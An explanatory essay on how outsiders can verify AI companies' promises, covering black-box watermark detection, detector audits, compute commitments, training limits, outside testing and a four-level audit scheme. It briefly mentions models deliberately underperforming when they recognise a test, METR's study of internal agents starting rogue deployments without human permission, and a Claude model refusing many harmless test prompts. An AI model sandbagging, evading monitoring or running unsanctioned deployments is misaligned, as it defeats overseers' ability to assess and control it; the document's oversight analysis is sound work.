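A statistical watermark is invisible in a single answer but can be detectable across thousands of them. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) presents three tests that need only prompts and answers, each for a different family of watermarks.

The first test checks whether word choices depend on the preceding words in a way that suggests a watermark. The tester asks the model to complete a sentence such as "I bought 7 7 7 7" with a random word from a list of four fruits. Ten verbs and nine digits give 90 versions of the sentence, and the tester submits each one 100 times. An unmarked model may prefer plums after "bought" and limes after "ate", but it should not strongly prefer plums after a row of sevens regardless of the verb. A watermark can cause that preference because the server calculates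 the keyed numbers from the last few tokens, which here are all sevens. The tester shuffles the 90 results 10,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce such a pattern.

The second test counts repeated answers. Some watermarks use a long key sequence and start each answer at a random position in it, so a prompt can have at most one different answer per position. If a tester requests 1,000 answers of 50 tokens, an unmarked model should give 1,000 different ones. A watermarked model would give about 251 on average with a sequence of 256 positions, and about 791 with 2,048. Aaronson's rule would be even easier to spot under a single key, since the same prompt would always give the same answer.

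The third test is for watermarks that switch off when the system has recently processed the same preceding words. The tester has the model copy a random string and then choose between two fruits. The tester makes 75 requests with a string the system has stored and 75 with its memory cleared. A clear difference between the two sets of choices suggests a watermark.

The first test cost less than $3 at OpenAI's prices in November 2024, and the other two together cost less than 40 cents. On seven open models, the tests found nearly all the watermarks they were designed for and rarely raised a false alarm. The first test also detected SynthID-Text on Gemma 7B, although Google's method differs considerably from the watermarks the test was designed to find.

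In 2024 Gloaguen and colleagues found no sign of a watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro. Those models are obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The researchers later tested the Gemini 1.5 Flash API and found no watermark there either. Google now says it marks API text but has not said when it started, so this later result is weak evidence that it started after 2024. The researchers did not test the Gemini website, where Google did claim to use a watermark, because they would have had to collect the answers by hand.

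### A black-box test of Claude

Gloaguen and colleagues had detected watermarks only in models they had watermarked themselves. In September, Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried the first test on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic said was watermarked. None of the ten versions of the test found a watermark.

A programming detail could explain this. SynthID-Text switches off for one token when the preceding sequence has already appeared in the answer. If Anthropic's version also counts sequences from the prompt as repeats, copying "7 7 7 7" from the prompt would switch the watermark off where the tester looks for it. Desyatirikov reproduced the problem on a small Qwen model, where the test easily detected the published version of SynthID-Text but missed a version that counted sequences from the prompt, even though the watermark remained active elsewhere in the answer.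 This does not show that Anthropic's code works the same way.

Two attempts to repair the test failed. In the first, the prompt described the digits ("twelve copies of digit 3") and left the model to write them out. This version falsely flagged an unmarked Qwen model, which tended to choose certain fruits with certain digits. The second used a prompt for two sentences and compared the choices in them. It worked on Qwen but flagged Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic did not yet list as marked. The Claude models avoided naming the same fruit twice, and the wording of the request had already influenced their first choice. Fable chose bananas in 42% of its answers to one type of request and 13% of its answers to the other.

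The final version used nine 40-digit numbers that differed only in their last digit. Each prompt gave the model one of these numbers with spaces between the digits and asked it to write the number without spaces before choosing a fruit. The unspaced sequence therefore did not appear in the prompt. How often Fable chose its favourite fruit varied by 57 percentage points depending on the last digit. For Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, neither of which Anthropic then listed as marked, it varied by 7 and 12 points.

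Even this result did not prove that there was a watermark. Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused some digits more often than others. This broke a condition Desyatirikov had set in advance, so under the plan the verdict was "inconclusive". An unmarked Qwen model also varied by 59 points in the same test, so a large variation alone is not enough to identify a watermark.

By 8 November, Anthropic listed Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 as marked, which unintentionally allowed a better experiment. Desyatirikov sent both models the same prompts again. Sonnet 5's variation had risen from 12 to 47 points, with no refusals. Its preferences across the nine digits now closely matched Fable's, with a correlation of 0.86. A natural preference for certain fruits would be very unlikely to appear in an existing model within two months and match another model's so closely.

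Haiku 4.5 hardly changed, and Desyatirikov could not explain why. But Anthropic still listed marking on Haiku 4.5 as incomplete on 13 November, so the requests may have reached servers without the watermark.

The change in Sonnet 5 is fairly good evidence that Anthropic started marking its text. Desyatirikov obtained this evidence with ordinary API access, using 2,304 answers from before the change and the same number from after it. Researchers who want to check a future announcement this way need to collect answers before the company starts marking.

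A positive result still shows little beyond the existence of a watermark. It provides no detection rate or false positive rate, and it covers only one model, accessed in one way and tested with very artificial prompts.

### Watermarks that prompts cannot reveal

A negative result proves even less, and for some watermarks no test without the key can do better. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) calls a watermark undetectable if no efficient program without the key can tell the marked model from the unmarked one. The program may choose each prompt based on earlier answers and compare the answers with those from an unmarked copy of the model. Its chance of reporting a mark must still be almost the same for both models, and the difference must become negligible as the key gets longer.

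If an efficient test that does not use the key gives 99% of unmarked models a clean result, it must also give a model with an undetectable watermark a clean result about 99% of the time. A clean result therefore cannot prove that a watermark is absent.

Christ and colleagues also showed how to build such a watermark. Outsiders can detect ordinary schemes because the same preceding words always lead to the same keyed numbers. In their scheme, the server begins each answer with truly random choices and tracks how unlikely the text has become. Once the opening is so unlikely that another answer will almost certainly never repeat it, the server combines it with the key to calculate the numbers for the rest of the answer, so each answer gets new numbers. The detector has no record of where the opening ends, so it tries every possible place until one gives a high score.

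The proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Very predictable answers have to stay unmarked, because a user could notice any change to them. Publishing the key would also let anyone detect the watermark by running the detector.

SynthID-Text and textGrain are not undetectable in this sense, because both reuse the same keyed numbers after the same preceding tokens. In 2024, Gloaguen and colleagues considered the undetectable scheme impractical, mainly because it generated text slowly. They tried a simpler variant that applies Aaronson's rule only after sufficiently unpredictable words. This variant was harder to detect with their tests, but also harder to detect with the company's own detector.

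A company could have an innocent reason for wanting an undetectable watermark. If no test can tell marked answers from unmarked ones, users cannot notice any loss of quality. Undetectability would therefore best address Gruber's complaint about Claude's writing, but it would also make black-box audits impossible.

Undetectability also limits tests of single passages. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings*, propose TTP-Detect, which uses a substitute model to amplify any watermark signal in a passage and then measures how closely the passage resembles marked text. It needs neither the key nor the company's detector, so an accused student could use it to get a second opinion. But it cannot work on an undetectable watermark, because undetectability means that no efficient program can tell marked text from unmarked text without the key.

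### An audit with the company's detector

With access to the detector, a researcher can measure coverage directly. Suppose a company says it watermarks five models in two regions, and customers can reach each model through the app, the API at its default settings, or the API at a low temperature. The researcher could generate ten passages of new prose with each of the 30 combinations and submit them all to the detector.

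Testing ten passages from each combination would be enough to discover that, say, one model was unmarked in the API, if the detector finds 95% of marked passages and wrongly flags 1% of unmarked ones. A marked combination should nearly always produce at least eight hits, and an unmarked one no more than one. Weaker watermarks need a larger sample. At the 39% detection rate that Nemecek and colleagues measured for 200-token passages, a combination that marked everything would produce two hits or fewer out of ten almost one time in five, so 50 passages would be safer.

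To get a single figure, the researcher can pool the passages. The share that the detector flags, called the hit rate, is not the same as coverage, because some marked passages escape the detector and some unmarked ones trigger it:

hit rate = coverage × detection rate + (1 − coverage) × false positive rate

Rearranging this gives:

coverage = (hit rate − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

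Suppose the detector flags 300 of 500 passages, a hit rate of 60%. OpenAI gave a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% for 400-token passages about psychology. At those rates, coverage is (0.60 − 0.01)/(0.95 − 0.01), or about 63%. That means about 314 passages carried the mark, and the detector found 298 of them and wrongly flagged two of the other 186. For a random sample of this size, the margin of error is about five percentage points.

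### Why the detection rate needs its own test

The coverage estimate depends heavily on the detection rate. If the 500 passages also included mathematics and code, the true detection rate might average only 75%, and the same 300 hits would mean coverage of about 80%. At a detection rate of 60%, 300 hits would mean that every passage carried the mark. A company could therefore make patchy coverage look complete by reporting a low detection rate.

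The researcher cannot assume that all text from the app is marked, because that is what the test is meant to establish. The test needs text that certainly passed through the watermarking software. OpenAI's API provides it, since customers can switch textGrain on themselves, but Claude has no such switch. The rate measured through the API may not hold for ChatGPT.

For Claude, the researcher could compare passages of different lengths. A weak mark is easier to find in longer passages, but length makes no difference if the text is unmarked. The table compares two explanations for a hit rate of 60% at 400 tokens. The estimates assume that every marked passage carries the same signal per token. The one exception is the 200-token figure for the strong mark, which uses OpenAI's reported detection rate of 80%.

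| Length of passage | Hit rate if all passages carry a weak mark | Hit rate if 63% carry a strong mark |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 31% | 51% |
| 400 tokens | 60% | 60% |
| 1,600 tokens | almost 100% | 63% |

If the hit rate stops rising at 63% as passages get longer, the other passages probably have no mark. The researcher should use the same kind of writing at every length, because a mixture of stories and code could also make the hit rate level off. A detector that reports scores would make it easier to tell unmarked passages from weakly marked ones, since their scores are distributed differently.

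Measuring the false positive rate requires a separate sample of human text, which can be anything written before the company started watermarking. The sample should match the generated passages in length and language and include the kinds of text most likely to be wrongly flagged, such as repetitive lists and legal boilerplate. With 500 human texts and a true rate of 1%, the researcher would expect five false alarms, but that result would be compatible with any rate from about 0.3% to 2.3%. Confirming a rate below 0.01% takes about 30,000 texts with no false alarms.

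### How far to trust the company's answers

The researcher chooses the passages and knows where each one came from, so the company cannot pass the audit by giving the same answer every time. But the company still produces all the results through a process the researcher cannot see.

In principle, a company with no watermark could pass the test by searching its archive of past answers. It would recognise every generated passage and report no mark in the human-written ones. A good AI-text classifier might do nearly as well. To guard against this, the researcher could include passages generated with the watermark switched off. An archive search or a classifier would flag most of them, but a real watermark detector should flag only about 1%. This control would not catch a company that recorded the watermark setting in its archive, and researchers cannot use it with Claude for now.

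Such an elaborate fraud seems unlikely, because a single employee could expose it. More plausibly, a company might recognise a research group's account and send its requests to servers that apply the watermark properly, or change the detector's threshold after the audit. Researchers can reduce these risks by collecting passages through ordinary customer accounts, submitting them through several approved organisations, and repeating part of the test without notice.

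The detector gives outsiders little help in checking whether watermarking makes answers worse or whether the mark identifies users. They can't measure the effect on quality unless someone can generate the same kind of answer without a mark. They also can't rule out that the mark identifies users, because a company could give each customer a different key and program the detector to try them all and report only that one matched.

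### What the key, code and logs would add

An auditor who held the key could run the detector on their own computer, so the company would not know which texts the auditor was testing and could not influence the results. In the EU, the AI Office can demand access to marking and detection systems.

The logs would show how much text each product generates. Suppose an auditor finds a mark on everything from a company's app and nothing from its API. If half the sample comes from each, the formula gives a coverage of 50%. But the real coverage is 90% if the app generates 90% of the company's text, and 10% if the API does. Without the logs, an outsider with the detector can find that the API's text is unmarked but can't tell what share of the company's text that is.

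The watermark's source code would reveal any rule that switches the watermark off when the next word is too predictable. Nemecek and colleagues argue that companies have good reason to use such a rule when a model writes code, where a watermark may do some harm and is hard to detect anyway. They want companies to publish the cutoff and the share of text below it, which would not reveal the key.

Their own tests also show why coverage is hard to define for code. Between 25% and 31% of the programs their models wrote with SynthID-Text were identical, character for character, to those written without it. The watermarking software had processed all of these programs, but nothing in them distinguished them from unmarked code. A company could honestly report 100% coverage for them, even though a detector would find no more marks than in code written by people.

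A company could also settle the dispute over quality for its own product. Nemecek and colleagues note that the company could generate matched answers with and without the watermark by changing one setting. Independent raters could then compare the answers without knowing which were marked.

The claim about user identification is the hardest to check. Nemecek and colleagues write that no external test can determine whether a company uses one key for everyone or a different key for each customer. Black-box tests may be a partial exception. Desyatirikov found similar fruit preferences in several Claude models, which suggests they share keys. Researchers could run the same test from two customers' accounts. If the preferences matched, the customers would probably share a key. Separate keys would be one possible explanation for a difference. No such comparison appears to have been published.

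Matching preferences would not rule out a second, weaker mark. In textGrain, for example, ordinary random numbers determine part of each word choice. If these numbers secretly came from another key linked to the user's account, the main detector would still work as advertised. An auditor would therefore have to trace the source of all the random numbers, count the keys, and check how the company assigns them.

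The auditor also has to confirm that the servers are running the inspected code. To do this, the auditor could generate some answers through ordinary accounts, then ask the company for the probabilities and random numbers behind each word. Running the inspected code on these numbers should reproduce the answers exactly. A match would show that the code could have produced those answers, but the auditor would still need to repeat the test at random times, because a company can change its software at any time.

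Nemecek and colleagues point out that no accredited body currently carries out audits of this kind, and no agreed protocol exists for interpreting the results. The task is not new, since auditors inspect how organisations manage secret keys in other security-critical fields.

### Watermarks that anyone can verify

Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Publicly Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, presented the kind of watermark that Aaronson had wanted, with a private key for marking text and a public key for checking it. Among their reasons was the conflict of interest when a company accused in court of generating a harmful text runs the only detector. The basic version hides a digital signature in the text:

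1. The model writes an opening of about ten tokens.
2. The server signs the opening with the private key. The signature is a string of 768 bits that looks random.
3. For each bit, the model writes another block of about ten tokens. A public formula turns the block into a 0 or a 1. If the result does not match the bit, the server discards the block and the model writes a new one.
4. A reader applies the same formula to the blocks, recovers the signature and checks it against the opening with the public key.

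Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature, so false positives are practically impossible and outsiders can't forge the mark on a new text. This is an advantage over publishing an ordinary watermark key. It would also simplify a coverage audit. For unedited texts that are long enough, the detection rate would be close to 100% and the false positive rate close to zero, so coverage would equal the share of texts flagged.

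The main drawback is that one complete signature takes about 7,690 tokens, or nearly 5,800 English words, whereas the EU's Code calls for a mark on texts of 200 tokens. Each block also matches its bit only half the time, so the model has to generate about twice as much text as it delivers.

The basic version is also fragile. Changing a word in a block has an even chance of changing its bit, and a single wrong bit makes the signature invalid. If someone edits ten different blocks, the signature survives about one time in 1,000. A long document can contain several signatures, and one intact copy is enough, but few chatbot answers are long enough for even one.

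A valid signature proves that the company's system marked the text. A missing signature is only weak evidence that the text came from elsewhere, because the company might not have marked the product that wrote it, or someone might have changed a few words. Fairoze and colleagues therefore go too far in suggesting that a company could use the scheme to refute an accusation, on the grounds that it would not be accountable for a text without its signature.

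This makes the scheme a poor fit for chatbots, though it might suit long reports that people publish unedited. Meta's two-key watermark, with its weaker public test, is closer to practical use.

### Proving that the detector was run honestly

A company could instead keep an ordinary watermark and prove that it had used the detector correctly. It would first publish a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the key without revealing it. With every result, it would supply a zero-knowledge proof, which would show, without disclosing the key, that the reported score came from running the published detector program on the submitted text with the committed key.

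Such a proof would answer much of Daniel Filan's question about how investigators could know that OpenAI had run its detector. It could be practical to produce, because a detector needs far less computation than a language model. For a 400-token passage with 30 rounds of SynthID-Text, the detector calculates only about 12,000 keyed scores. None of the companies that watermark their text appears to offer such proofs.

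The proof would not show that the company had used the committed key to mark its text. A company could commit to a key it never used, and its detector would then correctly find no match for that key. An audit with newly generated passages would expose this. A second, uncommitted key used for some customers would be harder to discover.

A simpler method would be to publish each key some years after the company stops using it. Anyone could then confirm that the key matched the earlier commitment and repeat the old tests. People could also forge the old watermark once the key was public, so only texts reliably dated before then would count as evidence. The signed records that the Code requires could provide that date.

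But publishing old keys would also let anyone check for watermarks in everything people had written with the model while those keys were in use. If a student used Claude to polish her English in 2026, a stranger could test her essays in 2030 without going through an approved organisation.

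## How other AI safety commitments compare

AI companies have promised many safety measures besides watermarks, including publishing safety documents, reserving computing power ("compute") for safety research, staying within limits on training compute, and letting outsiders test models before release. The table applies the same questions to each of these four.

| Commitment | Is it precise? | What evidence reaches outsiders? | Who can check it? | What follows a breach? |
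|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish safety documents | About the document, less about its contents | The document | Anyone can see that it exists, but few can check its accuracy | Criticism, and fines under some laws |
| Reserve 20% of compute for safety | Only partly | Almost none | The company | Criticism, if someone finds out |
| Observe a training compute limit | Yes | Rough clues, such as prices | The company, and regulators with access to its records | Depends on the law |
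| Allow outside testing | Rarely | The tester's report, if published | The tester | Usually nothing |

### Safety frameworks and model reports

In a safety framework, a company specifies in advance which model capabilities would be too dangerous without safeguards, and how it will test for them. One example from the Frontier Model Forum is the ability to help people with only basic technical training make biological weapons. A model report, also called a model card or system card, describes the tests of one model.

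At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Because the promise had a deadline, anyone could check whether the companies met it. Elon Musk's company xAI had only a draft ready by then, covering future models it was not yet developing. It promised a revised version within three months, missed that deadline in May 2025, and published the framework in August.

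Model reports have also been late or missing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. According to TechCrunch, Google considered the Gemini release experimental, and OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Both companies had promised the White House reports on "significant" new models, so outsiders could see that a report was missing but could not prove that one was due.

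Vague dates cause a similar problem. OpenAI promised the code for its text watermark "in the coming weeks", so nobody can say exactly when it became late.

California's SB 53 made some of these duties law in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model. It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the state would need evidence that a statement was false, and the company holds most of that evidence.

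Two risk reports from Anthropic show how hard it is to judge accuracy from outside. In the first, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument with access to unpublished material and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about use of the model. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative.

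METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. A reader of the public report could also have looked for such evidence, but could hardly have found the miscounted answer. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on internal evidence. METR had also received a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

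The second report, from August 2026, had a public and a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares their estimates of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In the public version, Anthropic described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

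The public statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader could equally have taken it to mean 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference matters because companies attach safeguards to thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

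### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work.

The promise specified a percentage, but its wording left a lot open. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips for four years. A fifth of that is 80,000 chip-years, where one chip-year is the use of one chip for a year. OpenAI could have kept the promise by giving the team 20,000 chips throughout, or by giving it 2,000 for three years and 74,000 in the fourth. The promise also covered only compute secured "to date", so 20,000 chips would have been a shrinking share of the total as the company grew, falling to 4% if it reached 500,000 chips.

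In May 2024 the team's two leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported days later, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that its compute had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly rejected its requests for more.

Outsiders could not have established this on their own, because OpenAI did not publish how much compute it had secured by July 2023 or how much the team had used since. The team's papers gave little indication of its usage, since the research for a paper can take one chip or thousands. The promise also set no schedule, so a journalist who suspected a shortfall after six months could not have shown that OpenAI was behind.

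The best evidence therefore came from people inside the company. But most of Fortune's sources were anonymous, and readers could not see the allocation records. Their account is credible, particularly alongside Leike's statement, but they did not say exactly how much the team received.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose records that would make such a promise checkable. A company would log all its computing work in GPU-hours (one hour on one AI chip), with details such as the user, chip type and purpose. Auditors would check the log, and the company would publish the totals. In their example, research on making models more capable falls from 66% of compute before a deliberate slowdown to 20% during it.

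They concede that the basic method would not be robust enough if companies had strong reasons to cheat. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with extra measures. If that means six percentage points, auditors could distinguish a team with 20% of the compute from one with 5%, but not reliably from one with 15%.

Someone must also decide what counts as safety research. Training a model to follow instructions can make it safer and easier to sell, so a company could come closer to 20% by reclassifying work it was already doing. Dean and Larsen suggest how to draw this line, but any auditor would still have to make difficult judgements.

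Anthropic has begun to publish such figures. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. The company says it plans to give outside evaluators enough access to monitor the figures.

### Limits on training compute

Some laws decide which models need extra oversight by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26. These thresholds are precise, but outsiders can usually only estimate whether a model exceeds them.

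In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of the compute used to train the company's models had typically been too high. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new performance records, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

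One outside estimator, Vladimir Nesov, revised his figures the next day in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. He had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations. A common rule of thumb explains both his old guess and his new one:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Parameters are the model's learned numbers. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to improve it. Nesov gave the number of parameters and the number of tokens per parameter, and the last two rows of the table follow from those two figures.

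| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Operations | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

Nesov had inferred the total partly from the cost of running the models and Anthropic's profit on them. Fairly modest changes to his assumptions cut it by a factor of four. The earlier guess was three times California's threshold, but the revised one is below it. Both are well above the EU's threshold, so the mistake would have made no difference there.

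Other estimates have been just as uncertain. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* mentions an xAI training run that some people put at 10^27 operations and others at about 10^26. Willison (2025) quotes a writer who said that, after he published an article, Anthropic contacted him to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model. As in December 2026, the correction came from the company.

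To enforce a compute limit, a regulator therefore needs the developer's records, at least for models near the limit. Outside estimates can still show which models deserve a closer look. An estimate of ten times the limit would be worth investigating even if it might be four times too high.

The disclosure also raises doubts about what the limits measure. Most of the year's Claude models would fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, although some were among the most capable in the world. As training methods improve, more models will fall below a fixed limit. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third, a model that once took 3 × 10^26 operations to train will take 10^26, and a second such improvement will cut that to about 3.3 × 10^25.

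backslashN thought the news was bad for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because a clandestine project might need less compute than the drafters had assumed. Nesov was less pessimistic because Kaplan's figure covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's largest could have taken more than 10^26 operations. If the dangerous capabilities appear only in the largest models, monitoring large clusters would still catch a project trying to reproduce them.

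One alternative is to limit pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies adopt common limits based partly on this measure. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could better understand and monitor its models.

Kaplan welcomed shared measures but pointed out that loss doesn't measure the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. According to Radar Digital, three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A limit on loss alone could therefore lead companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks.

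Loss is no easier for outsiders to check than compute. The companies measure it on different collections of text, so their figures are not directly comparable. Customers also normally use a model only after both stages of training.

### What an outside tester can confirm

Outside testing leaves better evidence, because someone other than the company has seen the model. Readers can use a published report to confirm what access a named organisation had, which tests it ran and what results it got. They usually cannot use it to confirm that the company released the same version of the model, acted on the findings, or showed the testers everything relevant.

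A result of "no dangerous capability found" is also limited by the number of attempts. If a model fails a harmful task 50 times out of 50, its true success rate could still be 6%, since a model with that rate would fail every attempt in about one such test in 20. At that rate, someone who tried 100 times would almost certainly succeed at least once. The real rate may be higher still if criminals write better prompts than the testers, or if the model deliberately performs badly when it recognises a test.

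For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and to a wide range of unpublished information. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust.

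The study examined agents that the companies used internally, so it was not tied to any product release. That made it more useful in one respect, because a pre-release test comes too late to catch harm that a model does during earlier internal use.

METR says the companies had no right to approve the final report but could redact or anonymise their own unpublished information. It mentioned redactions only where it considered them highly relevant, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its conclusions. Each company could also withdraw without explanation before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left.

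### The wording of the Paris Call

In November 2026, a group of governments and companies made a new commitment on outside testing at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. The French presidency published the commitment as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

Sources disagree on who signed the Paris declaration. The Dutch government's copy of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine countries and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and adding Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

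Developers promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could therefore decide that testing a particular model was not appropriate, or that its existing practice of testing only some models was enough. The commitment does not specify how long before release evaluators should get access, what they may see, or whether they can publish without the company's approval.

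In a stronger passage, the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards, with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". But national authorities must establish or recognise these standards, so the promise means little in a country without such standards.

The signatories also agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format, and developers promise mechanisms for shutting down models within their control. The declaration sets no deadline, no shared limit on risk and no penalty. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked enforcement power, according to Stanciuc.

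A company could easily make the promise testable by committing to give a named evaluator access to every new flagship model four weeks before release, and to let the evaluator publish its findings within 60 days. If the model came out and no report followed, anyone could see that. The vaguer wording probably made it easier to get competitors and governments to sign the same document. It may still help evaluators negotiate access, but it gives outsiders very little they could use to show that a company had broken its word.

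### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more demanding system. Independent auditors would have secure access to confidential information and use it to check companies' safety and security claims. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and rate how much confidence their conclusions deserve on a four-level scale.

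| Level | Typical length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | The model through an API, and some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of training logs, compute records and staff from several departments | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
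| 3: high | Several years | All models, detailed compute accounts and any internal process | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, auditors mostly trust the company's claims about what they cannot test. At level 2, they repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations and check that the model they examined is the one customers get. At level 3, they start to account for possible deception. Level 4 is meant to satisfy even governments that distrust each other.

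In a level 2 audit, auditors could have checked OpenAI's 20% promise against its compute records, as long as OpenAI had not falsified them. Checking a limit on training compute requires at least level 3, because a level 2 auditor could miss a training run that the company never mentioned.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

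METR's work at Anthropic later that year came close to level 2 on one question, how much faster the company was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that models were probably improving at about twice the historical rate on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

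Such wide uncertainty after eleven weeks of access shows that even when an audit establishes what a company's records contain, the company and the auditors may still not know what the records mean.

### Objections to auditing

Cost is probably the weakest objection to audits for the largest companies. Anthropic told a writer quoted by Willison that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If the figure was $30 million, a $1 million audit would have added about 3%. The same audit could be a serious burden for a small developer. Staffing is also a constraint. METR spent eleven weeks, or about half a person-year of work, on a single question at one company. A full audit of every leading developer would need many more experts than one small nonprofit can supply.

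Secrecy is harder to deal with. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern, particularly for people who want AI development to slow down, but the redactions prevent readers from examining the main support for the report's conclusion.

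METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brundage and colleagues propose going further by giving the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators. A board member could then ask about a problem that the public version left out.

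**Auditor independence** is hard to maintain even without fees. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models. Yet in its earlier report on four companies, METR acknowledged that its work depends on good relationships with them and that this affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. An auditor paid by the company has an additional reason to be lenient.

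Brundage and colleagues propose public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. From level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that already assess AI models, including METR, so they could benefit if auditing became standard. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it is a good reason for people outside the field to help write the rules.

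**Security** conflicts with thorough auditing because auditors with full access to a model could leak it or become a target for hackers. The companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments disclosed little about how they protect model weights, so it is hard to judge how much an auditor would add to the existing risk. A company could reduce the risk by having a few auditors work on its premises under strict confidentiality agreements, or by using software to summarise documents too sensitive to share. But auditors who see only what the company's own machines display must trust those machines, much as a researcher testing a watermark must trust the company's detector.

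Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They want findings to expire automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. Otherwise, a company could advertise a favourable audit of a model it had since altered.

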